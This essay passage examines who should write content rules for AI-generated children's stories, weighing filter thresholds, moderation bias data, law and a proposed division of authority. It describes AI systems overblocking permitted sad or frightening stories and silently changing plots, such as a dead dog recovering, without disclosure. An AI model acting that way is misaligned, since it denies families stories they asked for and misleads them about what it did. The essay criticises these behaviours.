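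The theory is also hard to apply precisely. Claudia Mills objected in 2003 that no upbringing can keep every option open, and that trying to do so may leave a child with no deep attachment to anything. *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* describes "considerable dispute" over exactly how even genetic selection or engineering would threaten the right. A single bedtime story influences a child much less than genes do, so a company would need strong reasons to invoke the right against a story.

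### Who loses the blocked stories?

A ban on a theme takes little away from most children. A child whose pets and grandparents are all alive can have a story about a picnic instead. The ban takes more from a girl whose brother has died, a boy in hospital who has made friends with a very sick child, or a family that fled a war. Under Dozily's rule against weapons and frightening scenarios, a story about a refugee family might have to leave out why they left home.

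In the formula, these children have a larger *B*. They may also have a larger *p*, because the subject is painful for them. Suppose a story has a 15% chance of harming an ordinary child, for whom *H* is 9 and *B* is 1. The threshold is 10%, so the filter should block the story. For a bereaved child, the chance of harm might be 30%, but if *B* is 6 and *H* is still 9, the threshold is 40% (6 ÷ 15), so the filter should pass it. A filter that considers only the risk would block the story for the bereaved child and pass it for the ordinary one.

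These numbers are based on the assumption that the story would help her, which isn't certain. In Brockington's experiment, the stories that helped children in intensive care were cheerful, and some grieving children would much rather hear about a dragon. The argument is that a grieving child, or an adult who knows her, should be able to choose. A child who asks for a story like her own life and is told that it isn't suitable might also conclude that she shouldn't talk about her life, though nobody seems to have studied this.

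Research on other groups shows that filters make some of their mistakes unevenly. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five moderation systems, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on more than 560,000 texts. Most were short online comments, but about 23,700 were longer texts chosen to resemble what generative AI handles, mainly summaries of films and television episodes. For each of nine groups, such as women, Christians and disabled people, the researchers calculated:

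suppression = share of the group's acceptable texts flagged ÷ share of all acceptable texts flagged

A value of 1 means the system wrongly flags texts about the group as often as it wrongly flags texts in general. Most of the systems reached 2 or 3 for at least one group. Anthropic's system, for example, wrongly flagged about 8% of the longer texts but 25% of those about men.

That result may be surprising, since men aren't usually the group people worry about. The researchers found that the systems' mistakes on the longer texts mostly involved violence of the kind common on television, which may partly explain it. The most consistent problem was with texts about non-Christian religions, which every system was more likely to flag wrongly or give worse scores, even after the researchers accounted for length and several other features.

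The reasons for the flags also followed stereotypes. The systems more often wrongly flagged texts about disability as self-harm, and texts about non-Christian religions as hate. A story about a girl learning to use a wheelchair could in principle set off a self-harm filter. Overall, though, three systems were somewhat stricter with texts about disability than with other texts, while OpenAI's system and Llama Guard, a filter built on Meta's Llama model, were somewhat more lenient.

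Google's system also scores texts for subjects such as "health" and "war and conflict". These scores estimate what a text is about, not whether it is harmful. A developer who used them to block stories would exclude much of what a sick child or a refugee might want to read.

Proebsting and colleagues did not test children's stories, and they call for further study of the effect on children's books. They counted film and television summaries as acceptable if they were rated as suitable for 13-year-olds, so some decisions they counted as mistakes might be right for a seven-year-old. None of their groups consisted of bereaved children, sick children or refugees. Still, the study makes it plausible that a filter's errors fall unevenly on children too. It also suggests that companies can reduce the problem, because the worst result for one system, Jigsaw's Perspective, was only 1.58.

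Looser filters also harm children unequally. They mostly affect anxious children, who are more likely to lie awake after a story that the rest of the class enjoyed. Proebsting and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons to "err on the side of caution". Any threshold a company picks will harm some group of children more than others, unless somebody can adjust the story for the child.

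### Can't they just read a book?

Defenders of strict rules can reply that a cautious AI deprives children of very little because they still have books. A child whose dog has died can read *The Tenth Good Thing About Barney*, which an editor has checked and generations of families have read. In the formula, *B* should count only what the AI story offers beyond the best available book. If the child can get a good book from the library, *B* may be close to zero.

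This is a serious argument, and the evidence on bibliotherapy gives it some support. No study has shown that a story written for a particular child comforts her more than a good published one. Leaving death to picture books and parents is a defensible choice for a toddler app, especially if the app isn't presented as a source of help with grief.

But the same reasoning applies to the harm. If the library also has the Grimms' "Snow White", a filter that blocks a new version of it prevents little fear, because the child can meet the queen and her iron shoes anyway. Suppose that the availability of books reduces both the benefit and the harm to a fifth of their original size. The threshold is then:

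0.2*B* ÷ (0.2*B* + 0.2*H*) = *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

which is the same as before. The reply favours blocking only where books replace more of the benefit than of the harm. That is true of suicide methods, which a children's library doesn't supply, and of a chatbot that promises a lonely child it will never leave. It is much less clearly true of an ordinary sad or frightening story.

Books are also a better substitute for some children than for others. Many books deal with the death of a pet or grandparent, but a family may struggle to find one about a stillborn sister, or about leaving Sudan, in a language the child reads. The family may also own few books or live far from a library. The children who would gain most from a made-to-order story are often those whose experiences published books don't cover. The argument that children can turn to books instead will also get weaker if AI comes to supply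 a larger share of the stories children hear.

Most importantly, a substitute works only if somebody knows it's needed. If an app declines to write about a dog's death and suggests *The Tenth Good Thing About Barney*, the family can find the book. But parents have no reason to look for another story when the app changes the plot so that the dog recovers, without telling anyone.

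## Who should write the rules?

Companies now write nearly all the rules on what an AI story for children may contain. Parents, governments, librarians and children each have some claim to a larger role. Who should write the rules depends on who knows enough about children and stories, whose authority families have reason to accept, who answers for mistakes, and whose rules can suit different homes and cultures.

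### Companies and their advisers

OpenAI consults outsiders more openly than Dozily, which names no advisers. The American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for US psychologists, reviewed an early draft of the Under-18 Principles. OpenAI quotes the APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, encouraging developers to be more protective of younger users. His statement supports precautions in general, so it isn't evidence that psychologists approved any particular rule, such as the one on violent roleplay.

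Common Sense Media and everyone.AI, a non-profit that studies AI and children, advised on the six teen policies for developers. According to OpenAI, the two groups helped decide what the policies should cover and refined the borderline cases. A gentle story about a death is the kind of case that needs such advice, but OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone discussed one.

OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) names six advisers, who work in psychology, cognitive neuroscience, paediatrics, public health and computing. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* counted eight at the launch, the other two being a psychiatrist and a psychologist who studies technology. None of the eight is known as a children's literature specialist, librarian or bereavement worker. OpenAI also consults more than 260 mental-health experts, some of whom may well treat grieving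 children, but its announcements about the teen rules don't mention anyone who writes or chooses children's books.

These advisers are well placed to judge the risks of self-harm and of dependence on a chatbot, where the evidence for strict rules is good. They may be less likely than a children's editor to notice that a story has lost its point because the dog survived. The pool of advisers is also small. Mathilde Cerioli, the chief scientist of everyone.AI, also sits on the council.

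OpenAI's wellbeing council has no veto over the company's decisions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that members unanimously opposed a planned "Adult Mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI had already told them that it meant to go ahead. It later postponed the launch indefinitely, partly because of internal concerns, but that was the company's choice. Advisers on children's stories would have no veto either.

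In *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026), OpenAI promises more consultation, through meetings with teenagers, families, clinicians, school psychologists "and others". These others could include children's librarians.

Companies do have advantages as rule-makers. They can test a rule on thousands of stories and change it within days, and nobody else can retrain the model. But they answer mainly for harmful content that they fail to block. OpenAI has started to publish results for under-18s in its system cards, the reports that accompany its models. The areas it lists include self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content, but not needless refusals or changed story endings.

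### Policies that outsiders can rewrite

OpenAI's teen policies are open source, so anyone can adapt, translate or extend them and propose changes in a public repository. A children's hospice could write a policy for stories about grief, with a quiet deathbed scene as an example of what's allowed and a detailed account of an overdose as an example of a violation. Developers could then use a policy written by people who work with dying children. everyone.AI has already written a policy on chatbots that encourage exclusive relationships or too much reliance on AI.

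Developers are equally free to add "no frightening scenarios", and OpenAI doesn't require them to tell parents which version they use. A better classifier policy also can't restore what the model has left out. If the model has learned to write stories in which the dog recovers, a classifier will pass the softened story even under the hospice's policy.

### Parents

Parents know whether their daughter has nightmares, what the family believes about heaven and how long ago the dog died. No company can know all this, and most people accept that parents may decide what a young child reads.

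The controls parents get are cruder. According to BetaNews' *OpenAI introduces parental controls for ChatGPT*, the filters on a linked teenager's account cover graphic material, some kinds of roleplay, viral challenges and extreme beauty ideals, and only a parent can switch them off. OpenAI seems to group these under one switch, so a mother who wanted her son to write battle scenes might also have to loosen the filter on beauty ideals. Parents cannot set how sad or frightening a story may be.

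Perhaps few parents would use such controls anyway. In January 2024, Snap's chief executive told US senators that about 20 million American teenagers used Snapchat and about 400,000 (2%) had linked their accounts to a parent's. Parents of small children are probably more involved. But if 2% of families linked accounts and a tenth of those changed a story setting, 998 children in 1,000 would still get the default, so whoever wrote it would be making the rule for nearly everyone.

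Parents may also worry about the wrong things. Yu, Sharma and colleagues interviewed 13 American parents and seven teenagers for *Exploring Parent-Child Perceptions on Safety in Generative AI* (2024). The parents mostly mentioned data collection, misinformation and inappropriate content. The teenagers were more concerned about becoming addicted to relationships with chatbots, people using AI to harass others in group chats, and the misuse of their own data. The sample is too small to represent teenagers in general, but their concern about addiction is much closer to the cases now in court than the parents' main concerns are.

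Children sometimes need something their parents have blocked. A father might block every story about death because he can't bear the subject, while his ten-year-old wants to read about a boy whose mother is dying. A violent parent might block stories about violent parents. Research reviewed by Yu and colleagues found that children strongly dislike overly restrictive controls, which can damage family trust. Parental authority therefore justifies letting parents adjust the rules, but not letting them remove every way for a child to get help.

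### What children's rights law requires

The Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989), which every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified, supports both protection and access. Four of its articles bear on stories:

- Article 5 covers parents' right and duty to guide a child in a way that fits the child's "evolving capacities".
- Article 12 gives children who can form a view the right to express it in matters that affect them, and to have adults take it seriously according to their age and maturity.
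- Article 13 protects a child's freedom to seek and receive ideas of all kinds, including through art.
- Article 17 commits states to encouraging children's books, and also to encouraging guidelines that protect children from harmful material.

General Comment 25 (2021) explains how the convention applies online. The UN committee consulted more than 700 children while drafting it. The comment accepts filters but says that restrictions on children's expression should be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and that children should get the reasons for them in language they can understand.

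An app that secretly changes a story so that a dead dog comes back to life gives no reason. Refusing with the message "we don't write stories about pets dying for children under six" would come closer to the standard, even if the rule was too strict. But the convention binds states, not companies, and a seven-year-old can't enforce it against an app. It also doesn't specify how much fear is harmful, so a government could cite Article 17 for a strict rule and Article 13 for a loose one.

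### Grimm in the Supreme Court

American law gives children's access to violent fiction unusually strong protection from government restrictions. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California law that restricted the sale and rental of violent video games to minors. The Court held that the First Amendment protects games as it does books, plays and films. The vote was 7 to 2, according to a summary by Middle Tennessee State University.

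California argued that violence was a special danger to children. Justice Antonin Scalia replied that the United States had no tradition of keeping violence from them, and his examples included the queen's punishment in "Snow White". According to an edited text of the decision from Oxford University Press, he also wrote that a state may protect children from harm but has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed".

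The Court also noted that California's studies of harm mostly showed correlations, and that one of the state's own experts had found effects of about the same size from cartoons. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, thought the research was good enough for legislators to rely on. Justice Clarence Thomas also dissented, arguing that the Constitution gives nobody a right to speak to children without going through their parents.

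*Brown* would make it very hard for an American state to ban sad or frightening children's books. It doesn't stop a company from banning them in its own app, because the First Amendment restricts only the government.

It is also unclear whether the decision covers AI-written stories. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), a staff analysis of a California chatbot bill, doubts that courts will extend children's right to information to machine-made text. It notes that an AI system has no message of its own to protect, but it also quotes the law professor Cass Sunstein, who warns that restricting AI speech may violate people's rights. A mother who asks for a story about her son's dead dog has something to say to him, and a ban would stop her from saying it that way.

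### Does any current law cover sad stories?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of that bill, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it. Earlier that year, OpenAI and Common Sense Media had proposed a ballot measure on the same subject. They halted it after a coalition of child-safety and other groups objected to its contents and to how the two organisations had pursued it.

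The full text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), has no rule about sad or frightening fiction. It covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship. An app that writes one story and stops is probably outside the law. From July 2027, operators must assess and reduce the risk of several harms, including "severe and reasonably foreseeable" emotional harm to "a reasonable child". A story that makes a child cry at bedtime falls well below that threshold. But a child is anyone under 18, and the law doesn't specify how old the reasonable child is. The July draft required companies to consider different age groups, but the final text dropped this requirement.

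It is less certain how the law applies to fiction about suicide. The law requires operators to have a protocol that prevents "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content" for all users. For children, it also requires a protocol against statements that promote such content. A story about a boy grieving for a friend lost to suicide doesn't promote it, but a cautious lawyer might still call the story suicide content. The company might then block the kind of story that the research on recovery suggests could help.

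The penalties also encourage caution, because they apply to violations but not to failing to give a child a story they needed. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and families can sue over serious emotional distress.

Parents gain control over the chatbot's memory, its notifications and the time a child spends with it (an hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes this). The July draft also listed parents' preferences for how the chatbot interacts with the child, which might have included themes, but the final list omits these preferences. The law also covers cases where a parent may be a danger to the child. A company need not alert a parent to a suicide risk if the alert could put the child in serious danger, and chatbots may still give children age-appropriate information about abuse.

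Britain's Online Safety Act (2023) goes further in regulating fiction. It requires services that children are likely to use to protect them from realistic depictions of serious violence against people or animals, and from graphic injuries. This includes realistic serious violence against a "fictional creature", so a realistic dragon fight could count, though a dog's peaceful death would not. These duties apply mainly to search engines and to services where users share content, so they could cover a story that somebody posts but may not cover one that a chatbot writes for a single child. The government announced in early 2026 that it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. Those duties would not cover a sad story, because it is legal.

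The European Union has no single rule either. Its AI Act bans systems that exploit a child's age to distort behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to keep minors safe. EU broadcasting law is more relevant because it restricts children's access to programmes that may impair their development, but it doesn't cover written bedtime stories.

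OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) proposes that European lawmakers require companies to prevent "developmentally inappropriate" content for minors. It gives graphic sexual and violent material as examples but doesn't define the term, so a regulator could apply it to almost any frightening story or to almost none. The blueprint also recommends letting users appeal when a company gets their age wrong, but not when a chatbot refuses to write a story.

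### Librarians and other professionals

Librarians have chosen stories for other people's children for more than a century. The American Library Association opposes restricting a reader's access because of age. It holds that parents may limit only what their own children read. Librarians still decide what to buy and where to shelve it, and many libraries publish their criteria and a procedure for reconsidering a book.

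This standard transfers well to story apps in one respect, because a family that wants no stories about death can avoid them without removing them for other families. But librarians choose finished books that they can read first, and anyone who wants a different book can look along the shelf. A model produces one version of a story, and a tired parent may not ask for another.

When local bodies decide under pressure, a few objectors can have a large influence, as recent disputes over school books show. The Washington Post analysed more than 1,000 challenges to school books in 2021–22 and found that 11 people had filed about 60% of them. PEN America, a writers' organisation, counted 6,870 instances of book bans in American public schools in 2024–25. In a school with 1,000 families, a book that offends one family in 300 will probably have at least one objector. If each objection can remove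 a book, the least tolerant families decide which books everyone's children can read at school.

Llano County, Texas, removed 17 books from its public libraries, including Maurice Sendak's *In the Night Kitchen*, in which a small boy appears naked. In 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that readers could not challenge the removals by claiming a right to receive information, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. American courts may therefore offer more protection against a state ban on selling a frightening story than against a library's decision to remove it.

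Most of these disputes are about sex, gender and race, and relatively few are about grief or monsters. But they still show the risk of basing rules on complaints. Although local control can reflect a community's values, a few determined people can use complaints to override them.

Bereavement workers, editors and child psychologists know things that librarians may not, such as which phrases confuse a grieving four-year-old. Each profession also sees a particular group of children. Hospice workers meet children who need stories about death, and clinicians who treat anxiety meet children who couldn't sleep after one.

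### Children

UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and Children 3.0* (2025), its latest advice to governments and companies, lists children's participation among its ten requirements. Companies have mostly asked adults about children instead.

In *If anybody finds out you are in BIG TROUBLE*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) let 37 American children aged 9 and 10 set their own standards for AI. The children chose accuracy, speed, clarity, creativity and social and emotional engagement, but then disagreed about the results. One rated a response "best" for creativity because she would never have thought of its designs, while another found the same response "bland". A child also complained that the AI was descriptive but emotionless.

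Safety was not among these children's main criteria, but they had tested tools for tasks such as cooking, sport and homework, not bedtime stories. Nobody asked them whether a character should die. Still, their complaints suggest that children this age can notice a lifeless answer that would count as a success on a safety benchmark.

Children's preferences in stories also change from day to day, according to the parents whom Chen and colleagues interviewed before building StoryMate. A setting that a parent chose may be wrong a few months or even days later, and only the child can say whether tonight's story is too frightening or not frightening enough.

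A six-year-old can't predict which story will give her nightmares, and a lonely teenager may want a chatbot that is bad for him. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children a right to be heard, but not a right to decide.

### Comparing the candidates

| Who would decide | Expertise | Legitimacy | Accountability | Fit to families and cultures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Strong on models and safety, weak on stories | Weak, since no family chose them | Lawsuits and bad publicity, mostly over underblocking | One rulebook for many countries |
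| Parents | Know the child, but may misjudge the risks | Strong for their own child | Little, except in cases of serious harm | Very good, if they use the controls |
| Governments | Depends on whom they consult | Strong in a democracy | Elections and courts | Poor for ordinary sadness and fear |
| Librarians and other professionals | Strong on books, grief or anxiety | Moderate | Published criteria, but open to pressure | Good where they know the community |
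| Children | Know what bores or scares them now | Strong claim to a hearing | Shouldn't bear the blame | Can change with the child's mood |

Companies have the most power but the least legitimacy. Governments have more legitimate authority, but a statute that specified how sad a story for a seven-year-old may be would suit very few seven-year-olds. Mexican families who bring their children to the Day of the Dead need different defaults from American families who avoid the subject of death. No candidate does well on every criterion, which is a reason to divide the work among them.

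### One way to divide the work

The division could have five parts:

- Fixed limits: legislators set a short list that no developer or parent can lift, covering usable methods of suicide or killing, sexual content for minors, and chatbots that encourage a child to keep secrets.
- Graded defaults: a panel of librarians, editors, bereavement workers, psychologists and parents writes the ordinary rules for several ages, after testing sample stories with children. Different countries could have different panels.
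- Family settings: a parent adjusts sadness and fear separately, or makes an exception within a single request. The child can always ask for a gentler story, and gets more say with age.
- Published reasons: the app tells the user when it refuses a story or changes the plot, and names the rule. The company publishes its rates of overblocking as well as underblocking.
- Appeal: parents, older children and authors can challenge a rule, and the panel has to answer in public.

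Suppose the ten-year-old whose father has blocked stories about death asks for one about a dying mother. The fixed limits and the default allow it, but the family setting doesn't. Under this proposal, the app would tell the boy that his family has turned off stories about dying, and suggest that he talk to his father or another adult he trusts. It would not substitute a story in which the mother recovers. He might be disappointed, but he would know that such stories exist and that somebody else could read one with him.

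Some of this has precedents. European law requires platforms to explain why they removed a user's post and to handle complaints about the removal, and Britain's Online Safety Act has a similar complaints duty. Neither law was designed for stories that a model declines to write. Film classification bodies already publish their criteria and hear appeals.

The proposal has weaknesses. Because so few parents change settings, the panel would hold most of the power, and the campaigners who now attend library board meetings would attend the panel's instead. A rule that complaints alone can't remove a theme, however many there are, would help, but only if panel members can't lose their seats for applying it.

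Governments could also abuse the fixed limits. A legislature that controls a list of banned content might add war, or families with two fathers. *Brown* offers some protection in the United States and Article 13 some elsewhere, but neither helps much where courts won't enforce it. Each entry should therefore require evidence of serious harm, and the list should expire unless legislators renew it.

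Small developers may object to the cost. Shared, open policies would save them from writing their own, but somebody would still have to pay the panel. A levy on large AI companies could fund it, though it would give those companies a reason to seek influence over the panel. Developers might also fear lawsuits if a parent chose a stronger story and the child was badly upset. The law would have to protect developers who followed the published rules, without excusing a developer whose app taught a child a method of suicide.

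It is hard for an app to publish reasons for changing a story when training has biased the model toward happy endings, because no filter has acted and there is no rule to cite. The app would need a second check that compares the finished story with the request to see, for example, whether a dog that was supposed to die still does.

Appeals come too late for the child who wanted the story that night, so the panel shouldn't wait for them. It could send each app a random sample of 400 test requests a year, written with parents and children, and judge the replies. The panel could then estimate the app's overblocking rate on requests of this kind to within about five percentage points (1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.049), without anyone reading a real child's stories.
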